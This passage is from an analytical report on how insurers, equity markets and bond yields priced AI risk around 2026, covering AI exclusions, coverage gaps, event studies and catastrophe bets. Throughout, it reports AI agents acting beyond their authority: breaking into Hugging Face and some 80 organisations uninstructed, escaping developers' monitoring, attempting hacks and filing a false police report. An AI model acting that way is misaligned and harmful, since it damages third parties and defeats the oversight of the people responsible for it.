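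Other companies saw a chance to sell new coverage. Cowbell announced a policy, starting on 1 January 2027, for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it covers losses when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. It can also pay for misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges. These terms closely match what agents had been doing that year, but the announcement doesn't show whether the incidents prompted the product or only helped to advertise it.

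### Whether prices moved

Marsh's quarterly index tracks what businesses pay when they renew their insurance. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that cyber rates fell by 4% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row. In the United States they were flat after a run of declines. The index's headline figures don't separate out technology companies' liability cover. The nearest category is financial and professional lines, where rates fell by 3%, according to ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026).

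| Line of insurance | Change in rates, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Property, worldwide | −10% |
| Cyber, worldwide | −4% |
| Cyber, United States | 0% |
| Financial and professional, worldwide | −3% |
| Casualty (liability to other people), worldwide | +1% |
| Casualty, United States | +6% |
| All lines, worldwide | −5% |

The flat American rate is weak evidence that insurers were responding to AI. Marsh found that underwriters were paying closer attention to cyber exposures linked to AI, but also to ransomware, privacy and dependence on suppliers. Prices were steadying in other lines too, including property, where rogue agents are an implausible cause. Property rates fell by 12% in the second quarter and by 10% in the third. Marsh attributed the rise in American casualty rates to litigation and large settlements. Some AI lawsuits may be among them, but the index doesn't show how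 many.

The index is also a crude measure of how insurers responded. Insurers had set the prices of policies renewed in early July before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the break-in. Most of the companies in the index don't develop AI, and many may barely use agents. If competition lowered premiums by 4% and worry about AI raised them by 4%, the rate would be flat, as it was in the United States. An insurer could also have kept the premium the same and capped its payments for AI claims. Fenwick mentions reports of higher premiums for some AI-related risks but gives no figures, and a few such increases could easily leave a national average almost unchanged.

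The same figures are much more informative about insurers' capital. Marsh attributed the falling rates to strong financial results, cheap reinsurance and new competitors, and a quiet American hurricane season also helped. Customers were generally getting higher limits and lower deductibles. Insurers short of capital would have offered lower limits and higher deductibles, especially in property insurance.

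### The Hugging Face break-in as an insurance claim

Nobody has disclosed which policies Hugging Face and OpenAI held, but Stewarts has analysed how typical policies would apply to such an attack.

The victim is in the strongest position to claim on insurance. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access, malicious code and attempts to overwhelm a system with traffic, whether a person or a program is responsible. It could pay for investigation, recovery, lost business and claims from third parties. AI exclusions that would prevent this are not yet common in cyber insurance. Customers further down the supply chain would find it harder to claim. If they lost business because Hugging Face was unavailable, they would need a policy that covers interruptions at another company, with wording broad enough to include this kind of event.

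The operator of the agents may get little help from its own cyber policy, which won't automatically cover its liability for an attack on someone else. A policy that includes "system failure" might cover it, but it isn't clear that a system has failed when it successfully breaks into another company's servers, and much of the damage happened outside the operator's network.

The operator's errors-and-omissions policy would probably pay only if the claimant showed that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack. Claims from people who are not the operator's customers may instead fall under general liability insurance, depending on the legal grounds. A broad AI exclusion could block coverage under that insurance, because some exclusions are worded to apply wherever AI appears in the chain of causes.

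Many policies also exclude harm that the customer caused on purpose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face appear to have done so deliberately, but OpenAI had not told them to. No court has settled whether an insurer can treat an agent's conduct as intentional wrongdoing by the company. Stewarts argue that it shouldn't, because intent is a state of a human mind.

How an insurer counts the attacks could matter more than any of these points. Suppose a liability policy pays up to $10m for each event after a deductible of $0.5m, with no yearly cap, and an agent breaks into 80 organisations. If each organisation loses $200,000, or $16m in total, the insurer owes $10m if the break-ins count as one event but nothing if they count as 80, because each loss is below the deductible. If each organisation instead loses $2m, the insurer still owes $10m for one event but $120m for 80. The insured company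 would therefore prefer a count of one in the first case and 80 in the second, while the insurer would prefer the reverse, and each would have reason to change its argument once it knew the size of the losses.

Directors' and officers' cover would matter if shareholders claimed that executives had mismanaged the risk or misled investors about it. Berkley's exclusion would remove this cover. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could also, in some circumstances, refuse a claim by citing an employee's internal report of a safety problem. Employees may make such reports under the voluntary agreement on internal controls that several developers signed in September.

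One incident can thus involve four or five of a company's policies, each with its own exclusions. Fenwick calls the result "gap risk". The policies may all appear to cover AI to some extent, yet none may cover the claim the company receives.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Besides the Australian health portal incident, these include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according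 to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

Even if the groups won and the suit did great harm to the developers, liability insurers might not owe much. A liability policy typically pays damages and the cost of defending a claim, but it doesn't usually replace the income a company loses when a court orders it to stop selling something.

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the same competition law. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his allegations, which no court has tested, that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incidents openly and strengthened its safeguards. It said Bonta was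 singling it out for a problem every major developer had found.

The two suits have different implications for insurance. Bonta's case rests largely on missing safeguards and poor monitoring, the kind of failure that errors-and-omissions policies are meant to cover. The nonprofits go further and allege that the developers know they have no reliable way to control their systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. As support, they quote the companies' own executives on the dangers of AI. An insurer could use such statements to argue that the developer expected the harm and so has no cover for it, which means that a claimant who proves what the developer knew may weaken the developer's insurance.

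OpenAI's defence might also worry an underwriter more than the accusation does, because if every major developer has the same problem, a ruling against one exposes the rest to lawsuits. The RAND researchers call this a legal shock, in which a court decision makes a common practice grounds for suing many companies at once. An insurer that covers all five developers could then face claims from each of them, even if their agents had never attacked the same target.

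### How much specialist cover exists

Munich Re sells a policy with a limit of up to $50m for errors by AI models. It covers companies that develop or use AI against poor performance, biased or invented output, privacy breaches and harmful content. Startups such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) specialise in AI risks. Lloyd's backs AIUC and has ties to Testudo. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic.

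These policies are small compared with what a large developer might have to pay. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers were accumulating potential liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50m policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion liability. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on this scale doesn't exist.

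AIUC has estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. That is almost seven times global spending on cyber insurance in 2025. AIUC and Testudo both sell AI insurance, so they benefit if customers think the danger is large and existing cover is inadequate. But a developer has told its own investors much the same, even though saying so is unlikely to serve its interests.

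In the registration statement for its share sale, Anthropic warned that its insurance might not cover all the liabilities its models could create. It added that any one insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to provide matching cover after a catastrophic AI incident, the National Law Review reports. Companies list many possible risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves from later claims that they hid something, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance market, since Anthropic presumably tried to buy cover before it went public.

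The statement mentions shortages of capacity and expertise. More capital would add capacity, but it might not fix a lack of expertise, because the investors supplying it still wouldn't know what to charge. Neither shortage is a capital shock, since insurers haven't lost money they once had available for AI. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

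A large developer may not need insurance for a moderate loss. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from its share sale (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), about 1,600 times the $50 million limit of Munich Re's policy. A small company that uses the same models has no such reserve, so a policy of that size could be worth far more to it.

### Foresight or an inability to estimate

From the order of events, insurers appear to have anticipated the incidents. They had written exclusions by January 2026, and some had thought carefully about how AI losses might spread. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warned before the summer that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries at once (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Insurers did much less about terrorism before 2001, when policies covered it automatically.

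Insurers do not seem to have foreseen AI agents breaking into other companies. They restricted general liability and directors' cover instead of starting with cyber policies, which pay for break-ins. Three months after the Hugging Face attack, Verisk was still only considering an exclusion for agents.

The exclusions fit better with the lawsuits that already existed. AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher, based on Testudo's data and cited by Carrier Management. In the database that RAND examined, 60% of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or improper training. Among 713 public incidents in another database, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes. An underwriter reading these records in 2025 would have worried about copyright, defamation and what executives told their shareholders, and several of the exclusions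 remove cover for these claims.

Insurers also had trouble estimating the risks they had noticed. Fenwick reports that insurers cited the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the chance of very large ones. The Actuary's *Insights* adds that insurers can't fully see how their customers build and govern AI tools. Both articles describe insurers who suspect that they are missing something important about a risk. The reinsurers Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed tended to refuse such risks at any price. The insurance industry has long used nine criteria to judge whether it can insure a new risk. Generative AI fails three of them outright and strains five more, according to a 2025 Geneva Association analysis cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

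Specialist insurers often test a model in simulations before they insure it, and some will sell cover after testing. This also suggests that other insurers excluded AI in large part because they did not know how risky it was. If they had known it would cause unacceptable losses, the tests would mainly have confirmed that. The specialists' coverage limits are low, though, and a model that rarely makes mistakes in a simulation could still break out of one.

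Insurers' inability to estimate the risk therefore better explains the early exclusions, but it doesn't explain why so many policies still don't mention AI. An insurer that finds a risk too uncertain to price, yet keeps covering it at no charge, is treating the risk as roughly zero. Some of these insurers may be neglecting AI. Others may have found their AI claims so far to be small and decided that an exclusion would lose them more in premiums than it saved in claims.

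Two of the six tests already have results. Insurers haven't lost capital, and premiums for unrelated risks such as property damage fell, so scarce capital doesn't explain their response to AI. The test of exposure has only a partial result. Berkley's exclusion applies to almost any software that makes predictions, as one would expect from an insurer that couldn't tell dangerous uses of AI from harmless ones. The reviews that began after July concern attackers and unauthorised access, the specific problems the incidents exposed, which looks more like learning.

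Those reviews are also some evidence that insurers respond to near misses, since they undertook the reviews without any reported claim. After July 2027, it will be easier to judge whether the incidents also changed prices, because most annual policies in force when OpenAI made its disclosure will have come up for renewal. Insurers will also be able to compare customers that use agents with those that don't.

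## How share prices and bonds have responded to AI risk

Insurers usually have to wait until a policy comes up for renewal to change its price, but investors can respond to news within minutes, so share and bond prices should have been the first to move after the AI incidents of 2026. Shares in large cybersecurity companies roughly doubled in less than six months that year, and shares in Anthropic rose by 16% on the day it said it would delay its next model to work on safety. But other news was affecting these shares at the same time, so it is hard to show that the danger from AI had much to do with either rise.

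### What an event study needs

Event studies, like those of utility shares after Three Mile Island, measure a share's abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. The share that fell by 5% in the earlier example had a β of 0.5 and an α of zero. Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early or investors can take time to understand it.

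Researchers estimate α and β from earlier prices, so the share needs a trading history. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which examines shares that became eligible for certain stock indices, uses prices from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. Stopping 30 days early helps keep leaked news out of the estimate. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) suggests using about a year of prices for a study of fines on banks.

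Researchers also need to know the date investors learned the news, which is seldom the date of the incident. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September. A study of Google's shares in May would find no reaction, even if investors cared a lot about such break-ins. Ideally, no other important news comes out at the same time. KTVU lists two announcements on 28 September, one about the attempted hacks of a Canadian government website and one about OpenAI halting the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Anyone who sold AI shares that day could have been responding to either.

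Even a well-chosen event is detectable only if it moves the share price by more than normal daily variation. Suppose a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day. By the usual standard, the abnormal return on the day of the event would have to be about 4% to be statistically significant. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $40 billion, or 4,000 times the $10 million expected cost in the earlier example of an agent that does $100 million of damage. Averaging over 100 similar but unrelated incidents would lower the threshold to 0.4%, or $4 billion per incident. Even if such a study found no effect, investors could still expect developers to pay hundreds of millions of dollars per incident.

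*Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) notes that an abnormal return shows that the prediction was wrong but doesn't show that the event was the reason. It adds that false detections become more likely when the way the market prices a share is changing a lot.

### Evidence from ordinary hacks and new models

Researchers could test how AI incidents affect share prices by starting from the list in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). It combines records of 1,901 incidents from three public databases and identifies the organisations that supplied or used each AI system. The study compares these incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, not with share prices. Researchers have already done event studies of news about ordinary cyberattacks and advances in AI.

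Most of the incidents of 2026 were break-ins, so investors' responses to ordinary hacks are a natural comparison. Event studies have generally concluded that a cyber incident significantly affects the victim's share price. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) also found abnormal returns significant at the 1% level when it used the usual calculation, but after correcting the margins of error, it found no significant effect overall. It did find that data breaches and attacks on health companies were particularly harmful. If investors barely respond to most hacks by people, we shouldn't expect a large response to a hack by an AI agent that caused little damage. However, these studies cover the victims, and a developer whose agent breaks into another company faces different costs, such as those from lawsuits and new regulation.

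Studies of AI advances show that investors respond to AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that are very sensitive to AI developments with shares that aren't. In the five trading days after a leading developer released a major model, the sensitive shares outperformed the others by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Releases by less prominent developers had a smaller effect.

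*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studies how 31 companies' shares responded to several news events about AI agents in early 2026. The clearest response came around 24 February. Trading in the eight companies that sell older kinds of financial software and services rose to about twice its normal level, but their average abnormal return was close to zero. The sixteen financial firms that depend heavily on older systems did worse. The heavy trading in the first group, with so little change in price, could mean that investors disagreed about what the news implied. But trading in the seven comparison companies also doubled, so something other than AI agents may have caused the increase.

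### Why cybersecurity shares rose

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, The National (2026) listed cybersecurity companies among the week's winners, but reported "no solid indication" that their shares had surged since the incident. Their shares were already up since the start of the year, Palo Alto Networks by about 80%, CrowdStrike by 62% and Cloudflare by a third.

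A group of leading cybersecurity shares tracked by Goldman Sachs roughly doubled between early April and late September, according to The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Stocks Soar Amid Mounting Concern Over AI Hacks*. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, in April. The headline connects the rally with AI hacks, and several more had come to light that week in late September. However, this period began more than three months before the Hugging Face disclosure, and the total doesn't show how much of the gain came afterwards. Finding out would require the shares' abnormal returns on each day that developers or governments disclosed an incident.

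Even a clear jump in security companies' share prices on those days would reflect expected sales rather than expected damage. A security company doesn't have to pay when an AI agent breaks into its customer's systems (unless its own product was at fault), and it may gain a larger contract. Insurance brokers are in a similar position after a catastrophe, and their shares tend to rise. Customers may spend more on security because the danger has grown, but also because the news has frightened them or a regulator has told them to.

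In late August CrowdStrike forecast more revenue than analysts had expected, and its chief executive called the AI boom the largest market opportunity in the company's history. Palo Alto's chief executive said in September that about $1 trillion of security infrastructure was already obsolete. Both companies sell replacements for that infrastructure, so they had an interest in making these claims, but investors had reason to take them seriously if customers agreed. If a company's share price jumped on the day of such a forecast, that would suggest investors were responding to expected sales. They would probably react less to the next break-in, because they would already expect customers to buy more protection.

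General enthusiasm for AI could have raised the same shares. Palo Alto's new product uses several AI models, including Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, so better models could improve the product as well as strengthen the attacks its customers face. Enthusiasm should also lift chipmakers and other AI companies, and it can fade without any change in the danger. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by more than 11% from early October to 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), an NPR report. More AI incidents were coming to light at the time, but a cybersecurity share with a β of 1.2 would have been expected to lose about 13% over those weeks if investors' views of the hacking threat had not changed.

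On 3 December, cybersecurity shares rose but most other technology shares did not. Palo Alto, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each gained about 13%, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon lost about 2%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell about 11%. On 30 November, Anthropic had published research describing theoretical attacks on two widely used cryptographic algorithms. On 2 December, eight technology companies had backed US government guidance urging organisations to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

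This fits the learning view better than the rally since April does, because the assets that moved were those most exposed to the weakness, a pattern that general enthusiasm for AI can't easily explain. But the research had already been public for three days, and US agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat to existing systems. Investors may have been responding to the guidance, which gives organisations a reason to buy new security products soon even if the attacks remain theoretical. The figures also come from a cryptocurrency news site that published them while the market was still open.

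### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Anthropic was the first listed company devoted solely to frontier AI, so its shares should reflect the risks of AI more directly than those of Google or Meta, which have large businesses outside AI. The same is true of SpaceX, which listed in June and develops AI but also builds rockets. WGCU reports that OpenAI had been on course to list in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the plan after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI, the developer with the most publicised break-in, therefore has no share price to study.

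| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 (offer price) | |
| 19 November | $97.17 (close) | First day of trading |
| 24 November | $79.42 (low at the time of reporting) | Insider sales had become public the evening before |
| 25 November | $73.85 (lowest price of the day) | |
| 27 November | $91.88 (close) | |
| 30 November | $106.45 (close) | Training delay, index purchases, encryption reports |
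| 2 December | $111.78 (close) | Technology companies back new encryption standards |
| 3 December | $121.04 (close) | |

The shares fell below the offer price on 24 November, at a time of public worry about Anthropic's safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on the day it listed, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. But investors could have known about much of this before they bought the shares. Anthropic's prospectus contained dozens of pages on risks, including the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Fortune's report on the researchers' departures appeared on 28 November, after the shares had started to recover.

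The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* gives other explanations for the fall. Technology shares had been dropping, and investors were worried about high valuations and the cost of data centres. A filing on the evening of 23 November showed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, had each sold more than $280m of shares to the banks that managed the offering. Those banks had also used their option to buy extra shares from the company. Banks managing a listing typically sell more shares than the company first offers, and cover the difference by using this option or buying in the market. Because Anthropic's banks had used the option, they no longer had that reason to buy when the price fell.

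News about Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI developers use, also makes Anthropic's share price harder to interpret. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and its shares rose by 31%. The S&P 500 and Nasdaq 100 had their biggest gains since April 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic's shares did not rise with the market. Mint's figures imply that they closed at about $87.70 that day, 10% below their first close. The market model would normally predict a rise, so a simple calculation would find a large negative abnormal return even though there was no new safety incident at Anthropic that day. Investors may have expected more competition from open-weight models, which users can download and adapt, because Huang strongly advocates them.

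On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The shares should have fallen if investors had expected the delay only to reduce the company's sales.

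Investors' belief that the company had become less likely to cause a disaster probably explains little of the rise in its share price. For this alone to raise the price by 15.9%, the six-week delay would have had to remove a 14% chance of a safety failure that made the shares worthless. Investors who thought the company was in that much danger would probably not have expected such a short delay to eliminate it.

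*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investment site Aktiencheck, suggests that the delay might also have improved Anthropic's position with regulators. Investors had reason to care, since WGCU reports that technology shares had fallen after the midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down. Utility shares may have fallen after Three Mile Island for a similar reason. But *Anthropic-Aktie* also notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indices, was adding Anthropic to its global index at the close of trading that day. Funds that track the index had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. The article concludes that outsiders can't tell what caused the rise.

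*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), another article on the site, also mentions reports of an upcoming Anthropic announcement about encryption and speculation that the company's November revenue had beaten expectations. It gives an opening price of $96.71, only 5% above the previous close. Nolan puts the opening gain at about 7% and says it followed the announcement. The shares then gained another 10% during the day. If investors were responding only to the delay, more of the gain would probably have come at once. The later gain could reflect purchases linked to the index, but investors may also have needed time to read Amodei's essay of more than 4,000 words.

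The shares had started to rise before the announcement. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives their lowest price as $73.85 on 25 November. By the end of the next trading day they had gained 24% from that low, more than they gained on the day of the delay. They rose another 8.3% on 3 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Large changes over a day or two were normal for this share, so the 15.9% is less remarkable than it would be for an established company.

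An event study can't resolve these questions, because only six trading days preceded the announcement. Six closing prices give five daily returns from which to estimate α and β, while *The Price of Permission* uses 221 days. The share won't have 250 days of history until about November 2027. Researchers can sometimes use similar companies as a benchmark instead, but Anthropic had no comparable listed rival. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* also notes that similar companies tend to have similar incidents. If every developer's shares fell after an AI break-in, the comparison would show no effect.

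### What happened to bond yields around model releases

The risk of a catastrophe large enough to harm the whole economy should matter even to investors who own no AI shares. It could change how much they want to save, and therefore the interest rates on government bonds. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked for changes in these rates around releases of new AI models. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

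Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell around the releases of AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Bond yields fall when prices rise, and for a bond that makes a single payment in ten years, a fall of 0.1 points means a price increase of about 1%. Most of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release and the days after it. They suggest that news may have leaked early, since outside experts had tried some of the models in advance.

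A central bank announcement or a bank failure could have moved yields at the same time, so the researchers tested how often chance would produce such a pattern. They replaced the real release dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and repeated this 5,000 times. In a second test, they kept the release dates but shifted the series of yields forwards or backwards in time. This allows for the possibility that developers time their releases in response to each other, but it assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period.

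They then divided the releases by how a forecast moved on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecast date for general artificial intelligence moved closer around 17 releases, which suggests that AI was advancing faster than people had expected, and further away around the other 13. The results below are p-values, the chance of a pattern at least this strong if the releases made no difference. The researchers adjusted them for testing many bonds at once.

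| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

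The evidence that yields fell is fairly strong for the faster-than-expected releases over the shorter period and weaker in the other cases. Removing any single date changed little, including the date of GPT-4's release, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when the collapse may also have affected yields. Removing certain combinations of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fell.

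Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models to the sample, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the release of closed models, in line with the original finding, but rose by about as much around open ones, so the average across all releases was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between models that brought Metaculus forecasts closer and those that pushed them back, the division that matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's results. With so few releases and so many ways to sort them, some divisions will look important by chance, and more releases are needed to tell which ones reflect real differences.

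### Why a fall in yields isn't a measure of safety

Standard theory links the interest rate on a safe bond, after inflation, to several beliefs at once. In simplified form,

r = d + h + γg − u

where d is how impatient people are to spend, h the yearly chance of an outcome that makes money worthless, and g the expected growth in consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and u is the effect of the additional saving they do when the future is uncertain. People who expect to be rich, or dead, have less reason to save, and borrowers then have to offer them a higher rate.

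The average release in the study is consistent with a fall in g of 0.049 percentage points. If γ is 2, this lowers r by 0.098 points. A fall in h of 0.098 points would have the same effect, so the yield alone can't show which belief changed. g and h could also move in opposite directions and cancel out. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty, the u in the equation, probably played little part.

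Even a change in h would not isolate the risk of catastrophe, because money would become worthless if everyone died but also if AI produced such abundance that nobody needed to buy anything. A fall in h could mean that investors had come to think either outcome was less likely.

The researchers could at least check whether h explains all of the price changes. A chance that money becomes worthless should change the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds with the same maturity date by the same proportion. But the ratio of their prices shifted around the releases for bonds with maturities of about nine years or more, so investors must have changed some other belief too, possibly about inflation.

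The size of the effect also makes the simple theory hard to accept. If a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome explained the whole fall in yields, and every release had the average effect, the 30 releases would have lowered that chance by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to put it at 2.93% or more initially, which amounts to at least a 59% chance within 30 years. Few investors are likely to have believed this when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their estimates may seem surprisingly large, and discuss how good news about AI could lower yields without making anyone expect slower growth.

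AI may mainly enrich people who already own shares and save much of what they earn. They would put some of the gains into bonds, pushing yields down. People who depend on wages might also save more if they expected AI to reduce their income. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean investors expect less growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this effect in the price of insurance against a US government default, which mostly did not move around the releases. They also found no clear response in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares.

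Bond yields would be even harder to interpret after AI incidents than after model releases. A break-in could convince investors that AI agents are more capable and more dangerous than they had thought. Investors might then expect faster growth and a higher chance of catastrophe, both of which would raise yields. But if they also expected governments to respond by slowing AI development, they might lower both estimates again.

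## Whether the worst AI outcomes can be priced at all

An investor can profit from foreseeing a disaster only if the disaster moves prices, the other side of the trade can still pay, and the money can still buy something. A wave of AI-assisted hacking would meet these conditions, but human extinction wouldn't. Economists disagree about the catastrophes in between, and about whether calm markets are evidence that the worst ones are unlikely.

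### Betting on a catastrophe

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should trade on that belief. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he recommends far out-of-the-money put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares until a certain date at a fixed price well below today's. These puts are cheap because they will be worth using only after a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and keeping the rest of one's savings in investments that gain when markets rise. He thinks most of the bad scenarios would include a period of great alarm, when the owner could cash in the puts "well before everyone dies".

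A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2023) had already made a similar case. Risk premiums, the extra returns investors demand for holding risky assets, were not especially high at the time, and the column also treated this as a reason to doubt the pessimists.

Cowen was responding to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers argues that betting on a fall in share prices would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to bet on rising prices, for instance by buying shares in Nvidia. They agree with the optimists that AI will transform the economy. Those who think AI is a bubble disagree with both groups and ought to bet against AI shares.

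Cowen doesn't accept profits on Nvidia shares as a test of anyone's fears about AI, because shares can earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong. He also argues that if markets are bad at pricing this kind of risk, as some say, then the puts are too cheap, which is another reason to buy them.

Whether puts are a good bet on an AI catastrophe depends on how likely the buyer thinks one is. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a put that allows its owner to sell at 70 during the next year costs 0.5. If the index falls to 40, the put is worth 30, or 60 times its cost. The buyer therefore breaks even on average if the chance of such a crash is one in 60, or about 1.7% a year. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years is only about 0.5% a year. If half of those catastrophes would crash the market while people could still collect, the relevant chance is 0.25%, well below what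 the buyer needs to break even. The put also pays after crashes with other causes, but its price already covers those.

If every investor shared this person's fear, the put would be worth about 0.575 instead of 0.5. Option prices can easily change by that much for other reasons. Calm markets are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect a catastrophe soon, but weak evidence that they see no serious chance of one. Buying puts could still make sense as insurance, which is how Cowen describes it, but someone who declines to buy them may sincerely fear a catastrophe.

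### Whether anyone would be left to pay

*You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times in September 2026, agrees with Cowen about the milder dangers. It says fear of AI hacking helped lift CrowdStrike's shares to nearly 200 times the company's forecast yearly earnings, although other causes could explain much of that rise. It also suggests that worried investors could buy credit-default swaps on regional banks, because hackers often target financial companies and small firms are more vulnerable than large ones. The swaps would pay out if a bank failed to repay its debts, but nobody has tested this trade.

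According to the article, there is little point in buying protection against the most extreme dangers, because the counterparties won't be around to pay. The same objection applies to disasters well short of extinction. If the seller of a put would go bankrupt in half of the crashes that trigger it, the put is worth about half as much to a buyer who realises this. Its price then understates the chance of a crash, and is most likely to leave out the worst crashes.

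One way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the pessimist in advance, since they couldn't collect or spend any winnings afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Caplan (2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colburn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan has paid Colburn $250, and if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation.

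Leaving interest aside, the bet favours Colburn only if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is above 50%. Someone who put it at 10% should agree to repay no more than about $278. Caplan also asks why pessimists don't borrow heavily to enjoy the years they think they have left. Most of them may not be pessimistic enough to do so, since someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% still expects to repay the debt with 90% probability.

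### What interest rates should do before a boom or an extinction

If a large part of the population borrowed and spent because it expected the world to end, interest rates would rise. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using interest rates to forecast when very powerful AI will arrive. They consider two extreme outcomes: AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and AI that wipes out humanity. Expecting either one gives people less reason to save, which should push up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

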